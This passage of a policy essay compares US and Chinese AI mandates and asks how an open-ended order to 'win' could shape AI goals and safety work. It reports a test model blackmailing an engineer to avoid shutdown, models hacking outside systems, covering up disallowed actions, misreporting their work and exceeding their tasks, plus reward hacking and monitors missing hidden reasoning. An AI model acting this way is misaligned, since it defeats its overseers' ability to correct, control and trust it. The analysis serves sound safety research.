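- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal requirements, though the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated the work as done (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

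These duties all concern how companies develop AI. None of them sets a target for how far ahead America should be, and a company could meet them all while China took the lead. They also include no stopping condition. The board committee must see that problems get fixed, but it has no instructions for a problem that nobody knows how to fix.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. In the statement carried by ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), he tasked it with coordinating the federal effort to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and with protecting Americans' interests. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that he had not said what powers it would have.

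The Force also has a much more definite assignment. Its members, who include the vice president and the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The period began when the Force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so it ends on 12 February 2027. The president's council of science advisers will write a separate report for the Force on risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks from biology and dual-use applications, and risks in "model control and accountability".

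Unlike the report, the task that Trump announced, keeping America in the lead, has no due date or clear point of completion. It also depends on what China does. The Force could submit an excellent report in February without getting any closer to completing that task.

The Super Intelligence Force's power over companies still consists mostly of pressure. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the October meeting. But they warned companies that they would not tolerate reporting incidents late or taking inadequate corrective action. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and similar problems.

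At a meeting in early December, the six companies accepted dates for the accord's commitments, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of its board committee. The pledges are still voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline before its auditor had examined any model.

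### What Congress has done

Congress has not created the AGI programme that the US-China commission recommended in 2024. It came closest in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee must study where advanced AI is heading, including progress towards AGI, and how the military should adopt and govern the technology, but it has no order to build AGI.

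The commission's 2025 report instead urged Congress to adopt a national goal, called "Quantum First", to gain an advantage by 2030 in quantum computing for cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. Being first still depends on what rivals do, but this goal has a date and three named uses, which the AGI recommendation lacked. Basu reported that Trump asked Congress on 29 September 2026 to write the term "Super Intelligence" into law, which was a more modest request than either of the commission's.

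### The official texts against the four questions

| Text or body | Names a result? | Verifiable? | Depends on rivals? | Afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, dominance | No | No | Yes | The US must maintain it |
| Genesis Mission | Yes, a working platform and listed challenges | Largely | No | The secretary updates the challenges each year |
| June 2026 framework | Yes, a testing process and terms of access | Partly; the tests are classified | No | Testing continues |
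| Renaming order | Yes, a new term | Yes | No | Agencies keep using it |
| White House accord | Yes, four layers of checks | Partly | No | Monitoring continues |
| si.gov, "We intend to win it" | No | No | Yes | Unstated |
| Super Intelligence Force, keeping the lead | No | No | Yes | Unstated |
| Super Intelligence Force, 120-day report | Yes | Yes | No | The government decides how to act on it |

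The government has stated no result for the goals that depend on rivals, and every programme with deliverables could succeed whatever China did. One could conclude that the talk of winning is only politics, because civil servants work from the operative clauses of an order, and no clause in the Genesis Mission or the June order requires an agency to keep going until China gives up.

The instruction to keep America in the lead could matter a good deal where officials have discretion, because it is the only statement of purpose that covers the whole effort. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reported that the task force is meant to guard against excessive rules, and Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) reported that it must reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Suppose the science advisers find that developers cannot reliably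 control their newest models and recommend a delay. Clayton would have to weigh that advice against the instruction, which has no exception for danger.

The orders, the Action Plan and the accord set no level of risk at which AI development must pause and no level of success at which the government would declare the race over. Ordinary government decisions could still end the programmes, whether or not America had won. The June order, for example, is subject to the availability of appropriations, so Congress could decline to fund it, and a new president could revoke it on the first day in office.

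## What does China say its AI programme is for?

Chinese government documents give three main goals for AI: to use it throughout the economy, to build it with Chinese chips and software, and to lead the world in it by 2030. The Five-Year Plan that China adopted in March 2026 mentions AGI in one clause. Many American supporters of a race assume Beijing wants much more than this, and they partly base their case for an open-ended mandate on it.

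### World leadership by 2030

The goal of leadership comes from the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), in which the State Council, China's central government, set targets for three dates.

| Year | Level of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
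| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications lead the world | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The core industry would have to grow by about 21% a year between 2020 and 2030. That is fast, but a government that expected superintelligence by 2030 would probably have aimed much higher. Statisticians can measure the industry's size once someone decides which companies count as AI companies. It is harder to check whether China leads the world, which also depends on what the US does.

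The State Council already considered AI a contest in 2017. It wanted China to build a first-mover advantage, strengthen its national defence with AI, and have military and civilian researchers share results. But its strategic objectives run only to 2030 and include no counterpart to the American instruction to maintain dominance, so a Chinese official could in principle declare them met.

### Superiority and self-reliance

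On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping chaired a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. The only earlier session on AI was in 2018. According to a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi said China needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to "win superiority in the field of AI". He wanted the country to master high-end chips and foundational software, and to concentrate on applications.

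Superiority is an open-ended goal, and Xi gave no date or measure for it. Self-reliance could be a bounded goal if it meant, for example, being able to train and run every important Chinese model on Chinese hardware. But Xi didn't define it, and chip designs keep improving, so China could reach self-reliance with one generation of chips and lose it with the next.

In DigiChina's forum on the session, *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, specialists disagreed about the speech. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought that China was trying to win through adoption rather than a race to AGI. She noted that after ChatGPT came out, the government worked on nationwide access to computing power and data instead of putting its main resources behind a few AGI champions. Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted that the summary did not mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language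 models. The invited expert, Zheng Nanning, also came from computer vision, an older branch of the field.

But Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote that for Xi and the Politburo it was "game on for AI supremacy". He thought they probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat. Loke and Triolo could both be right, because a government can want supremacy and expect it to come from better factories rather than superintelligence.

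### Adoption by 2027, 2030 and 2035

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the AI Plus plan, has the most precise targets. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents is to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and China is to have fully entered the stage of a "smart society" by 2035. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation, from crop breeding to care for the elderly, but does not mention AGI.

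These targets are close to bounded objectives, since China could meet them whatever the US did. But the plan doesn't specify whether 70% refers to people, companies or devices, or what counts as an AI agent. If any phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could reach 90% mainly through people replacing their phones.

Foreign observers have since described adoption as China's main goal. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, wrote that officials want AI throughout the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, wrote that Beijing also wants other countries to use Chinese systems, and so favours models that are cheap, openly available and easy to export. Osaji still considers this a bid for dominance. A country whose models run in most of the world's offices would have a good deal of power even if another country had the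 most capable model.

### A clause about AGI

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, has much more on AI than its predecessor. In DigiChina's forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan.

The clause on AGI in the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan* is in a section on algorithms. In the translation by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, the government will encourage work on AI agents, AI in robots and other technologies, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is ambiguous. Xinhua's English report, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), uses "artificial general intelligence". Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, prefers "general-purpose" AI, which describes the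 range of a system's uses rather than how it compares with people.

Even if the term means AGI, exploring pathways is a weak commitment. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that the phrase implies no near-term date and no confidence in any one method. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* suggests that Beijing may doubt that scaling up current methods is the only route, or not want to base national strategy on a contested concept. Costigan adds that the government's 2026 work report, which covers a single year, did not mention AGI.

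But this was new for a major national plan. A commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* argued that the plan matters more than earlier documents, because a five-year plan's priorities usually affect which provincial leaders are promoted. Ben Murphy, who manages translation at a Georgetown research centre, thought the plan had many aspirations but few specifics.

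The plan is firmer about hardware. Officials are to speed up work on an "independent, controllable" system of chips and software, and Trivium China reports that the plan allows "extraordinary measures" for technological self-reliance. But the plan provides only for feasibility studies of the largest computing clusters, which a race to superintelligence would need most.

Readers have also disagreed about the plan's tone. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called it "remarkably subdued" on AI, given that Chinese developers then had seven of the 28 highest-rated language models. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) described a confident bid for world leadership. Chorzempa noticed military metaphors and talk of winning the "strategic initiative" in fierce international competition, and compared them to the American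 Action Plan. The plan does express rivalry, but little of it concerns AGI.

### The Chinese texts against the four questions

| Text | Main goal | Names a result? | Verifiable? | Depends on rivals? | Afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | World leadership | Yes | The industry's size is; leadership only partly | Leadership does | Unstated |
| Xi's remarks, 2025 | Self-reliance and applications, for superiority | No | No | Superiority does | Unstated |
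| AI Plus plan | Adoption | Yes, 70% and then 90% | Partly; the rate has no definition | No | A further stage by 2035 |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | Adoption and self-reliance | Rarely | Mostly not | The "strategic initiative" does | A new plan from 2031 |

None of these texts makes AGI the main goal. The Five-Year Plan has an end date, when leaders have to decide what comes next, but the AI programme can continue after it. The 2021 plan's successor has nearly nine times as many references to AI.

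### What control means

Chinese statements about AI use "controllable" in two senses, which English readers can easily confuse. When Xi asked for an "autonomously controllable" system of hardware and software, he meant one that did not depend on foreign suppliers. He was talking about AI's risks when he asked officials to ensure the "safety, reliability, and controllability of AI". Achieving the first kind of control would not ensure the second, because a system built without foreign suppliers could still be one that nobody could correct.

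Xi also said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", and he wanted systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In DigiChina's forum, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, wrote that Chinese leaders had never before called the risks unprecedented. They added that Xi named no particular danger and may have meant anything from political content to human extinction. The AI Plus plan is more specific and less dramatic, listing opaque models, hallucinations and biased algorithms. The Five-Year Plan adds risk management throughout an AI system's life.

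In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned much more bluntly that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose aims conflict with human expectations, and that humanity might not survive (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). According to Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, no outlet of such authority had used stronger words about existential risk. But the article did not call for a slowdown, and it may represent only the journal's own view.

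Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen three days later. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and his Treasury secretary said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting adds little detail. Neither the AI Plus plan nor the AI chapters of the Five-Year Plan set a level of risk at which Chinese developers must stop.

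### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concluded in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) that China "does not yet appear bent on racing". They did not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and found that China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who believes that actors associated with the US constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance.

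China Brief (2025), from the Jamestown Foundation, argues the opposite. It says that China has been continuously interested in AGI since the 2017 plan, which it credits with making "generalizable" intelligence a research goal, and that the state is mobilising its institutions, elite laboratories and companies together. It refers to milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035, but the AI Plus plan's targets for those years concern adoption and a smart economy.

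The better examples of Chinese interest in AGI come from below the national level. Beijing's city government issued measures to promote general AI in 2023. That year Zhu Song-Chun, who directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, urged China to treat AGI like "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that gave the country nuclear weapons and its first satellite. This is about as close as a prominent Chinese scientist has come to asking for a Manhattan Project. But Zhu was making a proposal, and the city's measures were largely about data, computing power and large language models.

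Company leaders are more open about their ambitions. Costigan notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has publicly said he wants to create AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Chinese developers were pursuing AI that improves itself. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies have come to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

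In China, a company's ambitions can be hard to separate from a state mandate. In DigiChina's forum on the Five-Year Plan, Charles Sun of Yale wrote that the government uses subsidies and public contracts to make the choices it prefers cheaper, rather than directing companies to build particular models. If the government decided it wanted superintelligence, companies already working towards it could respond quickly.

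China's armed forces also want AI. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the Five-Year Plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, including autonomous systems. This is good evidence of a military competition in AI, but much weaker evidence of a race to superintelligence, because an army can buy many autonomous drones without wanting superintelligence.

### Computing power and export controls

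China is short of the chips such a race would need. In DigiChina's forum on the Five-Year Plan, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China said the country's scattered data centres all compete for the same limited pool of AI chips. She thinks the state can do little more to speed up chip research, so the plan is meant to get more out of the hardware China already has, partly by moving organisations onto large shared cloud services, which use chips more efficiently. She cites a state-backed estimate that puts China's rate of cloud use at about 28%, against roughly 60% in the US.

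The chip shortage is better evidence of what China can do than of what it wants. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress to both industry constraints and government policy. A government that could not win a race to superintelligence would have good reason to prefer competing on adoption. That preference might change if it could buy or make enough chips. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has already let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

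China drafted controls on AI exports soon after Rendall and colleagues commented on its lack of technology controls. The draft weakens one part of the case that China is not racing, because it suggests that Beijing now considers some AI too valuable or dangerous to export freely.

But Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, and Osaji counts this openness among Beijing's priorities. A government would be unlikely to encourage companies to give their models away if it believed those models would soon decide the balance of power.

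On the public evidence, China is competing hard in AI and some of its companies want to build AGI or something more advanced, but the state has not committed to reaching superintelligence first.

### What public documents cannot show

These texts leave room for doubt, however carefully they are read. ChinaTalk calls the April 2025 summary one of "precious few utterances" on AI direct from Xi, and state media chose what to include in it. Triolo notes that Xi uses study sessions to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. Toner thought the Politburo might be keeping newer issues from a foreign audience, though it might also have little interest in them.

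A secret project would leave few traces in a plan written for publication, so the plan's silence is weak evidence. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% estimate that China has a secret crash programme. She thinks that public documents would look this mild 70% of the time if the programme existed, and 95% of the time if it didn't. After reading them, she should lower her estimate to 24%. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

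Physical evidence is harder to fake than official statements. Harris and Harris argue that a data centre for superintelligence would use too much power to hide, and this applies to China too. If a race to superintelligence needs enormous data centres, their absence in China should reassure Washington more than anything Xi says. But Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make a project easier to hide.

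China's intentions can also change, so a document from 2025 shows at most what officials wanted then. Chinese leaders react to what they believe about the US, and Triolo wrote that they increasingly sensed that Washington intended to race to AGI, gain a decisive strategic advantage over China and use that advantage. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, American talk of a race could make it feel compelled to start.

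### Why the answer matters for an American mandate

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but cannot do so unless China does too, and China won't. He complains that people who defend American strategy this way often begin by admitting they are not experts on China.

The claim that Beijing is determined to build superintelligence also supports an open-ended mandate, because an American project that stopped at a fixed level might only give China time to overtake it. If Beijing mainly wants to use AI in its factories and spread it abroad, the US could pause work on superintelligence at much less risk. An instruction to "win" would also have to specify which contest, since the US could be first to AGI while most of the world used Chinese models.

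Supporters of a race can reasonably reply that China could be dangerous even if it isn't racing today. It could follow closely, steal a finished American model and then speed up. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on this possibility as much as on China's own research. But the risk of theft is mainly a reason to secure the laboratories, which is a more limited task than staying ahead for ever. A faster American project would also produce more valuable models to steal.

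Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can be certain what China's AI programme is for, and under an open-ended mandate that uncertainty is always a reason to continue. Congress could instead require regular intelligence assessments of China's computing capacity and tie the project's pace to the findings.

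## How could a project's mandate shape the goals of its AI systems?

A government can order a project to beat China without any of the project's AI systems having that goal. The order could still influence the systems by affecting what engineers instruct them to do, which training targets and tests engineers choose, whether schedules cut the safety work done before a system is used, and what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) may do without asking.

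### Direct instruction

A mandate could shape an AI system's goals most directly if someone wrote it into the system's instructions. Anthropic has tested something close to this in a fictional scenario, where an AI agent reading a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning of a model whose stated goal was to serve American interests. The model reasoned that decommissioning would end its ability to serve those interests, called blackmail an "ethical gray area", and decided to use the affair against Kyle. Its move from a national purpose to self-preservation illustrates instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means.

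After further training, the model considered five options in the same scenario, including blackmail, and accepted the shutdown on the grounds that it should serve American interests "through legitimate means". The national goal had not changed, so the difference in reasoning came from the training.

The wording of an instruction also affects how a model behaves. Kutasov and colleagues found that telling a model to "stop at nothing" to achieve its goals made it misbehave more often. Harris and Harris want the US to extend its lead by any means necessary, and putting that wording in an AI system's instructions could have a similar effect.

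### Training targets and tests

Training can also give a system a goal that nobody wrote down. In reinforcement learning, developers have a system attempt tasks, score the results and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A project ordered to stay ahead of China would choose tasks for their strategic value, such as breaking into a defended network. Training on these tasks would reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles, even if the system never saw the word "China". If the scoring is flawed, the system may learn to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

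The evidence for this route is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether training for capability had caused the blackmail, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, so it did not prepare the models to act with tools. In later experiments, reinforcement learning did not undo their improvements. But those experiments used tasks meant to make a model harmless, so they don't show what months of training on cyberattacks would do. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods would not prevent reward hacking if the training tasks encouraged it.

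### Schedules that cut safety work

A tight schedule leaves less time to find and correct a system's faults. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show why teams in a race might accept this even though they all want to avoid a disaster.

Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and only that team's safety level then matters. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

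A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 don't know how capable either of them is. If both start at total safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises that chance to 51%. The extra percentage point is worth about 0.01, because a win at this level of safety is almost always a success. Lowering safety also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the 50% of cases where the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so each team has an incentive to lower its safety.

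Winning becomes worth less as safety falls. At s = 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%, cutting safety by another 0.01 would make a team gain 0.005 and lose 0.005. Neither team then has a reason to change, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

With any number of teams that know nothing about capabilities, the equilibrium is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity mean less safety. A larger µ means more, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's, which produce these chances of disaster:

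| Case | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead in capability can keep a safety level of only 0.3 without letting its rival win. If it chose 0.35, the rival could win by dropping almost all its precautions, and would prefer a small chance of success to none. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and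 a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

This is a problem for tying an American project's pace to intelligence about China. Good intelligence could show that China is close behind and frighten Washington into cutting safety work. It could also show that China is not racing at all, a possibility missing from the model, where every team is always racing.

A project's mandate affects its enmity towards rivals, e. Under an order to win, a rival's success counts as a defeat, which pushes e towards 1. A bounded objective, such as reaching a set capability whatever China does, would put e near 0. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their model can also be solved for a race in which only one side has a bounded objective.

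Suppose that the US has e = 0, China has e = 1, µ is 1 and neither knows anyone's capability. The US then chooses total safety. China expects this, so it can raise its safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. China wins the race two times in three. Yet the US builds a safe AI first in 33% of cases, up from 25% when both sides raced, because half of its earlier wins would have ended in disaster. If China doesn't believe that the US will do this and keeps its own safety level at 0.5, the US builds a safe AI first in only 12.5% of cases, and the chance of disaster is still 44%.

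These percentages illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts. The model assumes that only one team can win, that precautions always slow a team down, and that enough precautions remove all risk. Real companies have also behaved better than the model suggests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some work in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. The next month, the heads of both companies joined a call for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

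In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. A secret state project could make the same adjustment without telling anyone.

### Authority given to agents

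A project that must stay ahead indefinitely has work that never ends, such as watching Chinese networks, defending its own and improving the next AI system. Its managers would be tempted to give this work to AI agents with wide access and no end date. An agent that already had a bad goal would then have more time and more ways to act on it, though the arrangement would not by itself give an agent a new goal. Agents could also accumulate permissions, much as government agencies tend to acquire new tasks.

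In Anthropic's original blackmail experiments, models from every major provider it tested showed some willingness to cause harm when they had enough autonomy and faced obstacles to their goals. In its summary, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic added that it knew of no such case in real use.

According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), Meta disclosed in August 2026 that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system. The model had internet access because an outside testing company had set up the test wrongly. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, along with other targets. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic mentions attempts by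 AI systems to cover up disallowed actions.

None of these companies was under a national order to win, so a bounded mandate would not have prevented the incidents. The incidents are evidence for limiting what agents can do under any mandate. An open-ended mandate makes such limits harder to keep, because someone can always argue that an agent with fewer restrictions would help the country stay ahead.

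### Why the mandate might never reach the system

One good reason to doubt all of this is that people divide large efforts with open-ended goals into limited tasks. A company may want ever more profit, but it asks an AI system to fix a bug or answer a customer. The Genesis Mission has a preamble about a race for dominance, but its actual work is a list of scientific challenges. An agency ordered to stay ahead of China would need chips designed, documents translated and software tested. Each of those jobs has an endpoint, and an AI system could do them without being told about the race.

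Developers also write separate rules of conduct for their models, and these rules can have a large effect. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage before the usual alignment training, in which they trained models on documents about a written specification of how the models should behave. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if their specifications differed. A project could have an aggressive mandate and still train its systems on a specification that requires honesty and acceptance of shutdown.

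A state wants AI systems that obey it. A general has no use for a weapon that chooses targets against orders, and an intelligence agency can't rely on an AI analyst that lies. A government preoccupied with winning might care about control more than a company does, since a system that pursued victory in its own way would be a rival for power.

The argument from limited tasks is strongest while people choose the tasks. If a project lets AI agents decide what to do next, it has to tell them the purpose of the work, which under an open-ended mandate is to stay ahead. The argument from written rules depends on who writes the rules. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about that question, and in a nationalised laboratory the state could write the rules itself.

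The state wants an obedient system, but wanting one isn't enough to produce it. Every team in the race model wants to avoid disaster, and they still cut back on safety. An obedient system would also carry out a bad order, so obedience alone would not limit an instruction to stay ahead for ever.

### Does alignment training carry over?

Rules of conduct can protect people from a bad instruction only if the system follows those rules in situations its trainers did not foresee. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with three fictional scenarios that tempted a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more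 such examples it fell to about 1%.

The most efficient training was quite different from the tests. It taught the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas, and matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text. This training also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. In another experiment, documents about Anthropic's principles, combined with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

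This gives reason to hope that written principles can withstand a mandate to win. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on close copies of a test raised the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. A project with a deadline could pass its own safety test this way and learn very little about whether its system was safe.

Lindsey was less optimistic in December 2026, writing that alignment training often carries over poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because *Teaching Claude Why* picked out the methods that worked best on a small set of failures. Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who monitor the model by reading its written reasoning may therefore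 miss more of its faults.

Faster safety research could ease schedule pressure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to correct ten known faults, including deception. The best fixes also worked on new tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, public benchmarks can measure all ten of these faults. A national project would put its systems to secret and unusual uses, where the worst faults may have no benchmark.

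In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Good conduct in today's systems is therefore weak evidence of how the systems a national project would build to win would behave.

### Could a project ordered to win have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company's researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

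Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that the model did not follow instructions closely enough and hid the truth about what it had and had not done. It also used outside tools and services and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking permission. These faults made autonomy dangerous, yet the model's main attraction was that people expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

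OpenAI made this decision in a competitive market while preparing to sell shares to the public, so competition alone does not rule out such restraint. A state project could have made the same decision for purely military reasons, because a system that misreports its actions could lose a battle.

The decision is harder if the faulty system would probably work. Suppose using it at once would secure first place but carry a 20% risk of disaster, while waiting for a safe version would give a rival a 30% chance of winning with its own safe system. In the race model, using the system now is worth 0.8 and waiting is worth 1 − 0.3e, where e is the value the project loses if a rival wins safely instead. With e at 0.5, waiting is worth 0.85, so the project should wait. With e at 1, waiting is worth only 0.7, and a director who took the order to win literally would go ahead.

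Much would also depend on who had the final say. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group made recommendations that the company's leaders could approve or reject, and a board committee oversaw those decisions. A state project could copy this arrangement, but its leaders would answer to a government that had told them to win.

Shelving a release may also be easier than halting internal work. A national project might have no public release to shelve, because it would use its best systems internally, for research or military work. The closer comparison is OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to halt some internal activities involving an earlier Astra model that posed a cybersecurity risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that the company had not said when its largest reinforcement learning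 run would resume. That pause came after public disclosures of hacking, and just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that did not slow down. A classified project would face much less of this public and political pressure.

The delay to the Astra line was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A project ordered to win could probably lose a month or two and still succeed. If the repair would probably take a year and intelligence indicated that China was six months behind, the mandate would give the director a strong reason to go ahead without it. The mandate would give no reason to wait unless it also specified which faults must stop the project and who could enforce that against the director's wishes.

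## What would an AI system told to secure national advantage be led to do?

Suppose one of a project's AI systems did acquire the project's mandate as a goal, and was capable enough to pursue it for years. "Keep the country ahead" doesn't specify any methods, but many researchers expect capable systems to settle on much the same methods whatever their goals. Some of those methods could bring a system into conflict with its own government.

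### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He expected advanced systems, even ones with very different goals from each other, to improve themselves, protect their goals from alteration, gather resources and resist being switched off. One of his examples was a chess-playing robot. It can't win games while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

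In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into the general thesis of instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would actually pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

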